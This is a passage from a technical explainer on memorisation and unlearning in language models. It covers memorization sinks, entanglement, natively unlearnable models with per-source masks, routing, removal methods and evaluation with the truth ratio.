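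The networks also lost some correct answers, with accuracy falling by up to 9 points on CIFAR-10. Most of those images were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original data set, so the network had probably memorised them too. The method separates what the network learned from single examples and what it learned from many, but it doesn't distinguish useful exceptions from errors. Across twelve combinations of $p_{\text{gen}}$ and $p_{\text{mem}}$, accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images ranged from 84 to 95 per cent after removal, and 2.8 to 6.9 per cent of wrong labels survived. Both figures were generally higher when there were more always-on neurons.

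Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues ran the first independent test of example-tied dropout on text in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2024), using four-layer models with up to about 7 million weights. Memorisation of planted sequences fell to almost zero, but the models also failed to learn ordinary data. One trained on number sequences reached 42 per cent accuracy, compared with 97 per cent for normal training, and those trained on Wikipedia text had infinite perplexity.

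Knowledge specific to one news article is harder to isolate than the effect of a wrong image label. A wrong label contradicts the general pattern, and while the image networks were learning the wrong labels, the gradients from correctly labelled and mislabelled images pointed in nearly opposite directions. A news article mostly agrees with what a model learns from other documents about grammar, vocabulary and the world, and only some of its content is specific to that article.

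### Natural text is harder to remove than random strings

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. They trained models with 344 million weights on 20,000 short children's stories from the TinyStories collection, plus 100 others that each appeared 128 times. For comparison, they attached strings of random tokens to the 100 repeated stories and trained other models on those versions. Both kinds of model memorised the repeated material.

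The researchers then tried to remove the memorised text with two post-hoc methods: Hard Concrete, which had done best in the tests by Chang and colleagues, and integrated gradients, which scores each neuron by how much it contributes to that text. Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively but left much more of the natural stories in place. With both methods, removing stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than removing random strings did. During training, the loss on the repeated stories had fallen together with the loss on new ones, so there was no separate phase in which the model only memorised.

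Ghosal and colleagues explain this by entanglement, the model's use of the same parts for memorised text and general language. Their theorem about linear networks gives a reason why training might produce entanglement. Suppose two features are active on a memorised text, each with strength 1. One also serves general language, and the other occurs only in this text. The output has to rise by 2. If only the unique feature's weight changes, the sum of squared weights is $2^2 = 4$, while splitting the change equally gives $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. When gradient descent starts from zero, both weights get the same gradient, so they move equally and end at the split solution.

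The proof applies the same comparison to a whole matrix. Let $W^*$ be the smallest weights that fit everything except the memorised text, $\Delta$ the change in output that memorising it requires, and $r$ the number of directions that $W^*$ already uses. Storing the text in a separate direction gives

$$\|W_{\text{separate}}\|^2 = \|W^*\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2,$$

whereas spreading the change over the existing directions and one new one gives at most

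$$\|W_{\text{entangled}}\|^2 \le \|W^*\|^2 + \frac{2\,\|\Delta\|^2}{r}.$$

The second is smaller whenever $r$ exceeds 2. An earlier result shows that gradient descent in such a network reaches the solution with the smallest weights if it starts from a suitable point, so it can't end at the separate one. But the argument assumes that the general features can carry the memorised text and that the existing weights are small. It also rules out only complete separation and gives no estimate of how much of the memorised text ends up entangled.

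Experiments on larger models suggest the same thing. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted new passages into the continued training of three Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, and compared them with shuffled versions of the same passages. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* reports that after one exposure, the largest model could repeat at most about 12 tokens of a normal passage on average, and about 5 of a shuffled one. The models usually also memorised normal passages better than shuffled ones after repeated exposure. When the researchers disturbed the model's internal processing of the opening words that trigger a memorised passage, it still produced many of the later tokens correctly. The model seems to recall some words and predict the rest as it would in any text.

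*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that even memorised noise can depend on general mechanisms. In a model trained on reasoning data that included some wrong answers, the parts that produced correct answers appeared to be a subset of those that reproduced the wrong ones.

Entanglement is only partial, though. Sakarvadia and colleagues developed BalancedSubnet, which learns a weight mask much as Bayazit and colleagues' method does. Pythia 6.9B could reproduce 89 per cent of a set of memorised passages before masking and 7 per cent after, while its perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7.

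In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) suppressed memorised text without needing a list of passages to target. They measured how sharply the loss, averaged over about 20 million tokens, rises when the weights move in a given direction. Directions that many texts use have a consistent curvature, while those that only a few passages use are nearly flat on average. Removing the flat directions from some of the MLP weights in OLMo 2 7B suppressed recitation of the targeted passages as well as BalancedSubnet did, and suppressed far more of the memorised text that nobody had listed. However, the model also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, so the method is a poor choice for removing one article while keeping the facts in all the others.

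### Confining repeated text by masking gradients

Ghosal and colleagues first tried to prevent entanglement by strictly dividing the neurons of each MLP into a general group and a memorisation group. Training on repeated stories updated only the memorisation neurons, and training on all other text updated only the general neurons. The division applied only to the gradients, so every neuron still took part in every prediction.

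Even with all neurons switched on, the resulting models were clearly worse than normally trained models at predicting new stories. The repeated stories also teach general language, but the general neurons couldn't learn from them.

Switching off the memorisation neurons made the models worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. Although those neurons had never learned from ordinary text, the general neurons had learned with them active. Suppose some ordinary text requires an output of 10, and the memorisation neurons happen to contribute 2. Training then adjusts the general neurons to supply the other 8. If the developer later removes the memorisation neurons, the output falls to 8, whereas a model that had never contained them would have learned to produce 10. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

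They also prove a version of it for a two-layer linear network that sees the memorised example once. Let $f_d$ be the network after removal of the memorisation neurons and $\hat f$ a network trained without the memorised example. After $N$ further training steps with step size $\eta$, the difference on an input $x$ is at least

$$\|f_d(x) - \hat f(x)\| \ge N\eta\,(1-\eta)^N c^2\,\|x\|,$$

where $c$ measures how similar the training inputs are to one another. At a step size of 0.001, the factor $N\eta(1-\eta)^N$ rises from 0.09 after 100 steps to 0.37 after 1,000, but then shrinks towards zero. The theorem therefore guarantees growing damage only for a while, and the evidence that it keeps growing comes from the experiment.

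Neither problem rules out restricted gradients in general. LACUNA let ordinary text change every weight, and later projects have had better results using restricted gradients to isolate broad capabilities. But for repeated documents, this strict division wasted useful training data and did not make the memorisation neurons safe to remove.

### Memorization sinks

The method that Ghosal and colleagues settled on brings example-tied dropout to language models. Shared neurons are active on every document. The remaining neurons in each MLP form a pool of sink neurons, and each document activates only some of them. With $h_i$ for the activation and $v_i$ for the value vector of neuron $i$, as before, the layer's output on document $d$ is

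$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{shared}} h_i v_i + \sum_{i \in \text{sinks}} m_i(d)\, h_i v_i$$

where $m_i(d)$ is 1 if the document's mask includes sink neuron $i$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient for $v_i$ contains the same factor $m_i(d)$, and so does the gradient for the neuron's key, so a document can't change a sink it doesn't activate. No further restriction on the gradients is necessary. In particular, repeated documents train the shared neurons like any other text.

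The steps are as follows:

1. The training code gives each document an identifier. In the larger experiments this is a hash, a number computed from the document's tokens, so exact copies of a document get the same identifier.
2. The identifier determines the output of a pseudo-random number generator, which picks the document's sinks. The code can recompute the mask whenever the document comes up, so it doesn't have to store one for every document.
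3. The model trains in the usual way with the shared neurons and the document's sinks switched on.
4. After training, the developer switches off all the sinks.

The small models had 4,096 hidden neurons in each MLP, of which about 2,870 were shared and 1,230 were sinks. Each document activated 30 per cent of the sinks, or about 370, so two documents had about 110 active sinks per layer in common, on average. Giving each document its own neurons would avoid this overlap, but there were far fewer sinks than documents, and the network would have to grow with every document added.

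Varying the sinks should also reduce co-adaptation. In the gradient-masking experiment, the memorisation neurons were present on every text, so the general neurons could adjust to a constant contribution from them. Here, each document has a different set of sinks, so the shared neurons can't rely on any particular set.

### Why the details collect in the sinks

The procedure separates general knowledge from knowledge specific to one document without labeling sentences as either. It works because training on each document overwrites some of what the model learned from others. When the model trains on the only article that names a whistleblower, both the shared neurons and the article's sinks learn the name. Thousands of other documents then train the shared neurons and weaken the name's trace there, but only some of them activate the article's sinks, so the sinks retain more of it.

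At the next repetition, the sinks still hold most of what they learned, so the model's error is smaller and both groups receive smaller updates toward the name. The sinks add to what they retained, while the shared neurons lose more between repetitions than they regain. In the later paper on NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues say that the sinks fit the fact first and that whatever has leaked into the shared neurons then decays.

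Two numbers are enough to show this. The following is an illustration with invented values, not a model of a real network. Let $a$ be what the shared neurons contribute to predicting a name and $b$ what the document's sinks contribute. The model has learned the name perfectly when $a + b = 1$, so its error is $e = 1 - a - b$. Both numbers start at zero, and each appearance of the document adds a quarter of the error to both:

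$$a \leftarrow a + 0.25\,e, \qquad b \leftarrow b + 0.25\,e$$

Before the next appearance, other documents interfere. The shared part $a$ loses half its value, and $b$ loses only 5 per cent, because few of those documents activate the same sinks. The first appearance raises both to 0.25. After the interference, $a$ is 0.125 and $b$ is 0.2375, which leaves an error of about 0.64 for the second appearance. Continuing in this way gives:

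| Appearance | Error when the document comes up | $a$ after interference | $b$ after interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Long run | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.79 |

The shared part peaks at the second appearance and then declines, although each appearance of the document still trains it. In the long run, switching off the sinks reduces the memory from 0.83 to 0.04. If the shared part and the sinks both lost half their value between appearances, as in ordinary training, each would settle at 0.17, and removing either would leave half of the memory.

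In the same toy model, general knowledge would mostly stay out of the sinks. If the other documents also contained it, training on them would push $a$ towards 1 between appearances of this document. The error would then be close to zero when the document came up, so $b$ would hardly grow. Switching off the sinks would remove almost none of that knowledge.

The toy model also shows why sinks must not be active too often. If a part keeps a share $r$ of its value between appearances, it settles at $0.25\,e\,r/(1-r)$. The shared neurons have $r = 0.5$. A sink that is active for a fraction $p$ of the other documents receives only that fraction of the interference, so it has $r = 0.5^p$. The 5 per cent loss in the table corresponds to $p$ of about 0.07, at which the sinks end up with 19 times as much as the shared neurons. They end up with 4.3 times as much at $p = 0.3$ and only 1.6 times as much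 at $p = 0.7$.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified layer with one repeated text. Suppose the text comes up $k$ times in $N$ training steps. The score that each group of neurons gives to the text's next token then satisfies

$$\text{shared} \le \eta k(1-c_{\min}) - \eta (N-k)\,\epsilon\, c_{\min}$$

$$\text{sinks} \ge \eta k(1-c_{\max}) - \eta (N-k)\,p\,\epsilon\, c_{\max}$$

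Here $\epsilon$ measures how similar the activations are on the repeated text and on other texts, while $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ bound the probabilities the model can assign. In both lines, the first term is the gain from the repetitions and the second is the loss from other text. The factor $p$ appears only in the line for the sinks, which lose less when $p$ is small.

The guarantee holds only when $p$ is below $c_{\min}/c_{\max}$, minus a small correction. That ratio would be only about 0.02 even if all the model's scores stayed between −1 and 1, and the main experiments used $p = 0.3$. So the theorem supports the direction of the effect but doesn't explain why such a high value works.

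The measurements fit the account better. The researchers followed one story that came up every 40 training steps. Under ordinary training, its loss kept falling as the model learned the story and rising as the model forgot it. With sinks, the swings later in training were smaller and the loss stayed lower. The error in the toy example likewise swings between 0.67 and 0.33 without sinks, and between 0.17 and 0.08 with them.

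### Results with text

On the TinyStories data, the model with its sinks switched off predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. It did better than a model trained without the repeated stories, so its shared neurons had learned something general from the repetitions. A normally trained model had nearly memorised the repeated stories, and its loss on them was close to zero. Switching off the sinks raised the loss on these stories to roughly 66 per cent of that of a model that hadn't memorised them.

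That is a large improvement but not full removal, which would have returned the loss to 100 per cent by the standard of the retrained model. The shared neurons or the attention layers, which have no masks, must still have held part of the stories. The loss with the sinks off began to rise late in training, as one would expect if the shared neurons were slowly losing what they had learned earlier. Longer training might therefore have removed more.

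Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, on one and two billion tokens respectively. Most of the training data came from SlimPajama, a broad collection of mainly web text, with 5,000 TinyStories documents mixed in. Repeating those documents helps a model write such stories but also makes it memorise them. The two baselines are therefore a normal model trained with the repetitions and a model that sees each story only once, which avoids most of the memorisation but gets less practice.

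With their sinks off, the new models kept the benefit of the repetitions. They predicted unseen stories about as well as the normal model, and at least as well as the one that saw each story only once. They also closed at least half of the gap between the loss on unseen stories and the much lower loss on repeated ones. This reduction in memorisation was larger when the stories came up 20 times. However, the training runs were short, with the larger model seeing little more than one token per weight, so the result is weak evidence about models that train for much longer.

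Further tests on TinyStories varied one setting at a time:

- **Activation fraction.** The method worked for a range of values of $p$, with the best result at 0.3. At 0.7 it broke down, probably because so many documents overwrote each sink.
- **Model size.** Sinks isolated memorised stories in models of every size tested, but smaller models lost more of their general performance. This may be part of the reason why example-tied dropout failed in the far smaller models of Sakarvadia and colleagues.
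- **Wrong identifiers.** The researchers gave repeated stories a random wrong identifier some of the time. Errors in up to 10 per cent of cases did little harm, but at 50 per cent the sinks no longer isolated the stories well.

The failure at 50 per cent fits the interference account. A story with a changing identifier trains different sinks each time, so no set of sinks gets the steady repetition it needs to learn the story before the shared neurons do. Every copy still trains the shared neurons. The test switches off all the sinks, which would remove even a story scattered among them, so whatever survives must be in the parts of the network that every document trains.

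This could matter a great deal on web data. A hash normally changes completely when a single token does, so two copies of an article with different headlines would get unrelated masks. Training on near-copies is much like training on one document with the wrong identifier. A developer would have to group near-copies first, and the experiments don't show how well the method works when automatic grouping makes errors.

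All these experiments use repeated text and measure how well the model predicts it in normal use. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial prompts could extract the stories after removal, and they didn't run a relearning test. Their later work on NULLs includes both tests.

Ghosal and colleagues also switched off all the sinks together, and the project's website lists removing single sequences as future work. That would be difficult with $p = 0.3$, because permanently deleting one document's roughly 370 sinks would also delete, on average, 30 per cent of every other document's sinks. Removing one article among millions requires masks that overlap much less and a way to choose which mask to apply when a user asks a question.

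## Building and querying a model with one mask per source

Memorization sinks collect what a model has memorised so that a developer can discard all of it together. Natively unlearnable LLMs (NULLs) keep the sinks and use what they store. A question about a particular source switches on that source's sinks. To remove a source, the developer disables only its sinks.

NULLs differ from memorization sinks mainly in the identifier that determines the mask. In the larger experiments with memorization sinks, the identifier was a hash of the text, so only identical documents were sure to have the same mask. In NULLs, the identifier represents the text's source, so two passages from one source get the same mask even if they have no sentence in common. Ghosal and colleagues suggested in *Memorization Sinks* that domain or topic labels could make it possible to unlearn whole data sources, and they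 built such models a year later.

### Deciding what counts as a source

The developer has to choose the sources before training, and this choice determines which removals are possible afterwards. For copyright claims, each publisher or author could be a source. Privacy requests may require every document to be its own source. A developer could also group news by publisher and forum posts by author.

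The researchers tried two definitions of a source. In their Wikipedia model, each of about six million articles is a source. For a second model, they sorted C4, a large collection of web pages, into 5,000 clusters of pages with similar content, added the seven Harry Potter books as one more cluster, and treated each cluster as a source. They trained that model, which also has a billion weights, on 3.8 billion tokens.

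With the second model, a developer can remove the whole Harry Potter series in one step, but can't remove one volume on its own. To remove one web page, the developer must remove its whole cluster, which on average holds up to 760,000 tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace*.

### Inside a layer

Each MLP layer of the Wikipedia model has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. Most of the neurons are therefore sinks, whereas 70 per cent of the neurons in the earlier small models were shared. Each article activates 100 of the sinks, so a token uses 600 of the layer's 8,500 neurons, or about 7 per cent.

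As with memorization sinks, a pseudo-random number generator seeded with the identifier picks the 100 sinks. In pseudocode, with the key vectors in K and the value vectors in V:

```
sink_mask(source_id):
    seed the random generator with source_id
    draw 100 different positions from 1 to 8,000
    return 8,000 entries: 1 at those positions, 0 elsewhere

mlp_layer(x, mask):
    h_shared = activation(x · K_shared)    # 500 neurons
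    h_sinks  = activation(x · K_sinks)     # 8,000 neurons
    h_sinks  = h_sinks * mask              # the extra step
    return h_shared · V_shared + h_sinks · V_sinks
```

The extra step multiplies entry by entry. Everything else is an ordinary MLP, and training uses the ordinary loss.

During training, the code blocks attention between documents. The model trains on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and a Wikipedia article averages only about 760, so one stretch often contains parts of several articles. Each token gets the mask of its own article, but attention would normally let it use everything earlier in the stretch. If an article about a chemist came before one about a village, the village's sinks could then learn something about the chemist.

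The Wikipedia model was trained on all the articles seven times, about 32 billion tokens in total. That is 32 tokens per weight, compared with little more than one for the largest previous model with memorization sinks. Each update used 128 stretches of text, so the whole run took about 244,000 updates, with roughly 35,000 between one pass over an article and the next. In the earlier small experiments, the repeated stories appeared 128 times in a far shorter run. The Wikipedia model's sinks had to retain an article's details for much longer, with only seven passes to learn them.

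Training on each article also updates the shared neurons and the attention layers without restriction, so anything they store from the article remains when its sinks are off. Roland and colleagues' own method partly shields the shared weights from data that someone may later want removed, and they call this difference potentially important.

### Choosing a mask for a prompt

During training, the code knows which article each token belongs to. A user's question has no such label, so the system has to guess the source, a step called routing. For each source $s$, the developer averages the vectors that represent the tokens of its training text and stores the result as the source's embedding $e_s$. The system embeds the prompt $q$ too and picks the source with the highest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

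$$s^* = \arg\max_s \frac{e(q)\cdot e_s}{\|e(q)\|\,\|e_s\|}$$

It then regenerates that source's mask from the identifier and runs the model with it.

Unlike the masks, the embeddings take up space. If each embedding has 2,000 two-byte numbers, six million of them take up 24 gigabytes, about twelve times as much as the model's weights. Compression would reduce this, and a model whose sources are 5,000 clusters needs almost no space for embeddings.

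The researchers test the model in two settings. In Sink-On, it runs with the target source's mask. In Sink-Off, it runs with the mask of the next-closest source, which the router would pick if the target were no longer on its list. Sink-Off therefore keeps 100 sinks active per layer, as in training, rather than turning them all off.

The researchers don't report how often the router picks the right source. In the Sink-On tests on Wikipedia, they supply the mask for the article that the question is about. Those results therefore show how well the model answers with perfect routing, and a user who has to rely on the router may get worse answers.

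The masks are random and do not depend on content, so two articles on similar subjects have unrelated masks. If the router picks the second-closest article instead of the right one, the model runs in the Sink-Off condition, as if the right article had been deleted for that prompt. The answer remains available only if the shared neurons or the other article's sinks also hold it.

### How often would the router be wrong?

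Search engines face a similar problem, and their first result is often wrong. According to *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), keyword search over Wikipedia ranked the right item first for only 16 to 25 per cent of questions in three standard collections, and in the first ten for about half. Methods that compare embeddings do better. In *Rankify* (2025), a toolkit for testing such methods, the best one ranked a correct result first for 50 per cent of questions in the collection Natural Questions and 62 per cent in TriviaQA.

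Newer embedding models still have this problem. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) examines searches by people looking for a particular website. For 30.8 per cent of this traffic, embedding search ranked the right page between second and tenth. Some errors are mild, such as offering an encyclopedia article on Epic Games instead of the company's shop. But the query "wa web", meant for WhatsApp's web version, led to the government of Western Australia.

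None of these figures carries over directly to NULLs. Many prompts name the subject of an article, which makes routing easier, and a whole article is a larger target than a short passage. But the systems in these comparisons are built for search, while an average of a language model's internal vectors is not. Wikipedia also has long runs of very similar articles, such as those on small villages or minor footballers. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) points out that embeddings may fail to tell items apart in such crowded regions and recommends matching exact keys there. For Wikipedia, the router could first check whether the prompt contains an article's title, but this wouldn't help when a question describes its subject without naming it.

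The closest measurement of what a wrong choice costs comes from a similar kind of model. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters, split each into 16 smaller ones, and continued for four levels, down to 65,536 clusters. A cluster can have its own block of extra MLP neurons, called a memory, which the model loads when a question's embedding falls into that cluster. To simulate errors, they took a 160-million-weight model with memories at the finest level only. For each question they tried the closest memory and its 15 siblings, the other clusters split off from the same parent, and averaged the results. The questions came from two sets of school science exams:

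| Memory loaded | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 27.1% |
| Closest | 60.9% | 29.9% |
| Average over the closest and its 15 siblings | 55.8% | 28.2% |

The average includes the closest memory. Without it, the siblings average 55.5 and 28.1 per cent. On the easier set, therefore, loading a neighbour's memory neither helps nor harms.

A hierarchy can reduce the effect of such errors. A larger model with memories at three levels gave the correct atomic number of fermium, 100, even when only the coarsest memory was right, though some of the details it added were wrong. When the coarsest memory was also wrong, it answered 92, the atomic number of uranium. NULLs have no level between the neurons shared by all sources and the sinks used for one source.

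The router also has no option for prompts that resemble no source, such as a request to rewrite a sentence more politely, so it still picks the closest article. Pouransari and colleagues trained a fixed, generic memory alongside the others and used it for one training sequence in 17, so the model has something neutral to load when no source fits. A fixed set of sinks could probably serve the same purpose.

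### Questions that need more than one source

Suppose a user asks which of two obscure composers was born first, and each birth date appears only in that composer's own article. The router picks a single article, so the model has access to at most one of the dates. The researchers leave such prompts to future work.

How much this matters depends on how many sources each question needs. *Stochastic RAG* (2024) uses several collections of questions and claims based on Wikipedia, and in most of them each entry has a single supporting article. But 12 per cent of the claims to verify in FEVER need more than one article, and every question in HotpotQA is designed to need two.

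One remedy is to apply the masks of several close sources together. This would work only if the right sources were among them, and the second is often hard to find because the question may not mention it. In *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026), a search by embeddings failed to return both necessary passages in its first five results for 2,359 of 7,405 HotpotQA questions. If routing worked equally well, applying five masks at once would still leave out a necessary source for about a third of such questions.

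The model has also never trained with 200 or 500 sinks active, and their combined contributions might be too large. But Roland and colleagues found that their much larger modules worked together without loss, even though no training step had activated them all at once. Nobody has reported the same test for NULLs. A developer could also split the question into two simpler ones, route each separately, and have the model compare the answers.

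Long conversations raise a similar difficulty, since a mask that suited the first question may not suit the fifth. Choosing the mask again for each reply would add little time. In Pouransari and colleagues' system, routing took 7 milliseconds of the about one second needed for a 40-token answer.

### Two ways to remove a source

The simpler way is to never apply the source's mask again. The developer deletes the source's entry from the router's list, and prompts that would have matched it go to the next-closest source instead. This takes effect at once, needs no gradient updates or training data, and is easy to reverse if the removal request was a mistake. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) uses the term "functional forgetting" for methods like this, which change what the model does when it runs but leave its weights unchanged.

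Pouransari and colleagues tried a crude version of this. When they kept a 410-million-weight model from loading the best-matching sixteenth of its memories, its accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70 to 20 per cent. They didn't compare it with a retrained model, and a sixteenth of the bank is a lot to block for one topic. NULLs make the same operation much more precise.

The second way is to permanently set the keys and values of the source's 100 sinks in each layer to zero. This is "structural" in ERASE's terminology because it changes the weights. It is also less precise, because articles share sinks. With six million articles each using 100 of the 8,000 sinks, each sink belongs to the masks of about 75,000 articles, and all of them lose it when it is zeroed. Each deletion removes an average of about 1.25 per cent of every other article's sinks.

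If users can reach the model only through a company's servers, the first way is usually enough, because the company controls the router and no prompt can switch on a mask that the router doesn't offer. As long as the company chooses the masks, customers who fine-tune the model through its service also can't train the disabled sinks, except for the few that the active mask includes. This may not satisfy a law that requires erasure, because the trained sinks are still on the company's disks.

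### When outsiders hold the weights

Deleting an entry from the router's list provides almost no protection if the model's weights are public. Anyone with the weights, the code and the source's identifier can regenerate the mask and run the model as if the entry were still there. If the identifiers are article titles or numbers from one to six million, they are easy to guess.

The attacker doesn't even have to know which number belongs to the article. Suppose he has a passage of 100 tokens from it. He can run the passage under every mask and keep the one that predicts it best. A model needs about two operations per weight and token, so the search takes

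$$2 \times 10^9 \times 100 \times 6\times 10^6 = 1.2\times 10^{18}$$

operations, or about an hour on one high-end GPU. A secret key mixed into every seed would prevent this search. But the attacker could then try to learn a mask by gradient descent, as Bayazit and colleagues did with ordinary models, by looking for sinks that make the known passage more likely. This might be easier than in an ordinary model, because the knowledge was deliberately gathered in a few places.

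Developers therefore have to zero the sinks before releasing weights publicly. Roland and colleagues likewise suggest deleting their dangerous modules before publication. A company could keep an intact model on its own servers and zero the sinks only in the copies it gives away. It should also remove the source's embedding from any router it publishes, since the embedding summarizes the removed text.

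After the sinks are zeroed, no identifier can restore them, and an attacker can use only whatever remains in the shared neurons, the attention layers and the sinks of other articles. Neither removal method helps with requests that arrive after the weights are published. The developer can publish a new version, but existing copies will still contain the article's sinks.

### Requests that match no source

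People who request a removal rarely think in terms of a developer's list of sources. The researchers tested only requests that match a source exactly, and they describe handling other requests as an open problem.

Some requests are too narrow for a mask that covers a whole source. For example, a man may want one false sentence about him removed from a long article. The developer can disable the whole article, which also removes everything true in it, or leave the sentence in. The developer might also be able to disable the article, correct the text, and train the corrected version into new neurons while keeping all other weights fixed. Experiments by Pouransari and colleagues make this plausible. They added memories to existing models and trained only those memories, which raised the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 3 270M on atomic numbers from 1.7 to 49.2 per cent. But they used 1.1 trillion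 tokens to train a whole bank of memories, so the result is only weak evidence that a model could learn a single article this way.

Other requests involve many sources. A songwriter may want the model to stop reproducing a song whose lyrics are all over the web. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched a training corpus for the text of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching passages in at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics pages, these included a Python file, a restaurant review and a newspaper report on a flash mob. Lyrics can also match text written before the song. About a fifth of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" appears, in runs of seven words, in a corpus older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

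Finding the right documents is thus a separate and difficult task. Jha and colleagues used keyword search to choose the training text for a post-hoc unlearning method, which they tested in six models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They counted the passages that a model would continue word for word with a probability of at least one in a thousand. With one of the search corpora, the count fell by 21.4 per cent on average for the works they wanted to suppress and by 23.4 per cent for those they wanted to keep.

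Masks would avoid some of the damage that this unlearning method does to unrelated works. But disabling the sinks of 147 documents might not remove the song, and it would remove what the model learned only from the flash-mob report and the restaurant review.

Text repeated across sources is partly stored in the shared neurons. This is usually desirable, as with the year the WHO was founded. But if every document containing the text must be removed, the shared neurons might still store text that a model retrained without those documents would not have learned.

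The toy model of shared neurons and sinks, with the same values as before, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let $n$ documents contain the same line, evenly spaced. The shared neurons then keep a share $r = 0.5^{1/n}$ from one appearance to the next, instead of 0.5, so they lose less and less as $n$ grows. The table shows how much of the line they hold in the long run, where 1 is perfect memory:

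| Documents with the line | Shared neurons, if each document is a source | Shared neurons, if all form one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

The numbers are invented, and a real network would behave less neatly, but the pattern probably holds. Disabling all ten documents leaves 0.38 of the line if each was its own source, but only 0.07 if they were one source from the start, because then every appearance trains the same sinks. So a developer can't simply choose the smallest possible sources and combine them later. For a song, it would be better to group all the copies before training, but the developer would have to know in advance that someone will ask for its removal.

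### Training after pretraining

The models described so far only continue text. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers post-train it, first on example dialogues and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The researchers haven't yet tried post-training with NULLs. Roland and colleagues say they haven't tried it with their modules either, and they think it could strengthen or weaken the separation.

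A dialogue about photosynthesis doesn't come from a Wikipedia article, so the developer has to decide which sinks should be active while the model learns from it. If the router chooses them, training on the dialogue changes the sinks of whichever article is closest. If no sinks are active, the model trains in a state it has never been in before.

Reinforcement learning could also move facts out of the sinks and into the shared neurons. When the model answers a question correctly because the right article's sinks are on, and training rewards the answer, the update strengthens that answer in the shared neurons too. Over many such questions, the shared neurons could learn facts that the developer meant to keep removable. The developer could freeze the shared neurons, but they are also the ones that most need to change when training an assistant.

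Post-training also changes the token vectors that the router depends on, so the developer would have to either keep a copy of the old model for routing or recompute all the source embeddings. Recomputing them means running the model over all of Wikipedia once without updating its weights, which takes about a twentieth of the compute used in the original training run.

The researchers suggest adding a loss penalty for changes to the existing separation. They also want to give post-training data its own removable sources, so that a company could fine-tune a model on its users' conversations and later remove those of one user. For ordinary models, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites further evidence that fine-tuning on unrelated data can undo post-hoc removal. NULLs might resist this better, because a source's details are stored in neurons that stay off, but this would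 have to be tested on a fully post-trained model.

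## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

To test whether an article is gone, an assessor can first ask the model about it and next ask about related articles, because a removal that destroys those too is of little use. The assessor can then compare the answers with a retrained model's and finally try to force the knowledge back out. Ghosal and colleagues ran all these tests on NULLs, but split them between two models, one with Wikipedia articles as sources and one with the Harry Potter books as a source.

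### Scoring an answer

Simply marking each answer right or wrong would waste information. A model with a billion weights may rank the right answer third, which still suggests that it has learned something. The truth ratio captures this by dividing the likelihood of the correct answer by the average likelihood of plausible wrong answers:

$$\mathrm{TR} = \frac{P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\tilde a \in A} P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

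Here $q$ is the question, $\hat a$ a paraphrase of the correct answer, $A$ the set of wrong answers, and $|\hat a|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents keep answers from scoring low just because they are long. An answer with two tokens of probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 scores $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$. Ghosal and colleagues treat a fact as recalled when the truth ratio is above 1.

Take Ada Lind's birthplace again, with invented probabilities:

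| Answer | Mask on | Mask off |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo (correct) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Bergen | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Turin | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Lima | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average of the wrong answers | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Truth ratio | 4.0 | 0.75 |

The fact counts as recalled with the mask on and as forgotten with it off, but this result depends on which wrong answers the question offers. If Lagos, at a probability of 0.01, replaced Bergen, the average probability of the wrong answers with the mask off would be 0.02 and the truth ratio 1.5, so the same model would count as recalling the birthplace. A ratio above 1 also doesn't mean the model would answer correctly. With Oslo at 0.05 and the original wrong answers, the ratio is 1.25, although the model gives Bergen a higher probability than Oslo. The measure therefore works best for comparing models on the same questions with the same wrong answers.

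The truth ratio comes from *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark of questions about invented authors. *TOFU*'s version is inverted, with the wrong answers in the numerator, so a low value there means good recall. It scores a paraphrase of the correct answer because a model may have memorized one exact wording. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that a method's score on this benchmark depends heavily on whether the test uses the original answer or the paraphrase.

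### Writing and sorting the questions

The researchers made the questions for the Wikipedia model from factual sentences in the articles. They discarded sentences that were grammatically incomplete or had fewer than two named entities, such as people, places or organisations. A sentence with two entities can have one left blank while the other still shows what the question is about. GPT-5 then turned each remaining sentence into a fill-in question and wrote wrong answers to go with it.

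The researchers also needed to know which facts should remain after the removal. They used software that finds sentences with nearly the same meaning to check whether each fact appears in more than one article. They classified the facts that do as shared and the rest as article-specific.

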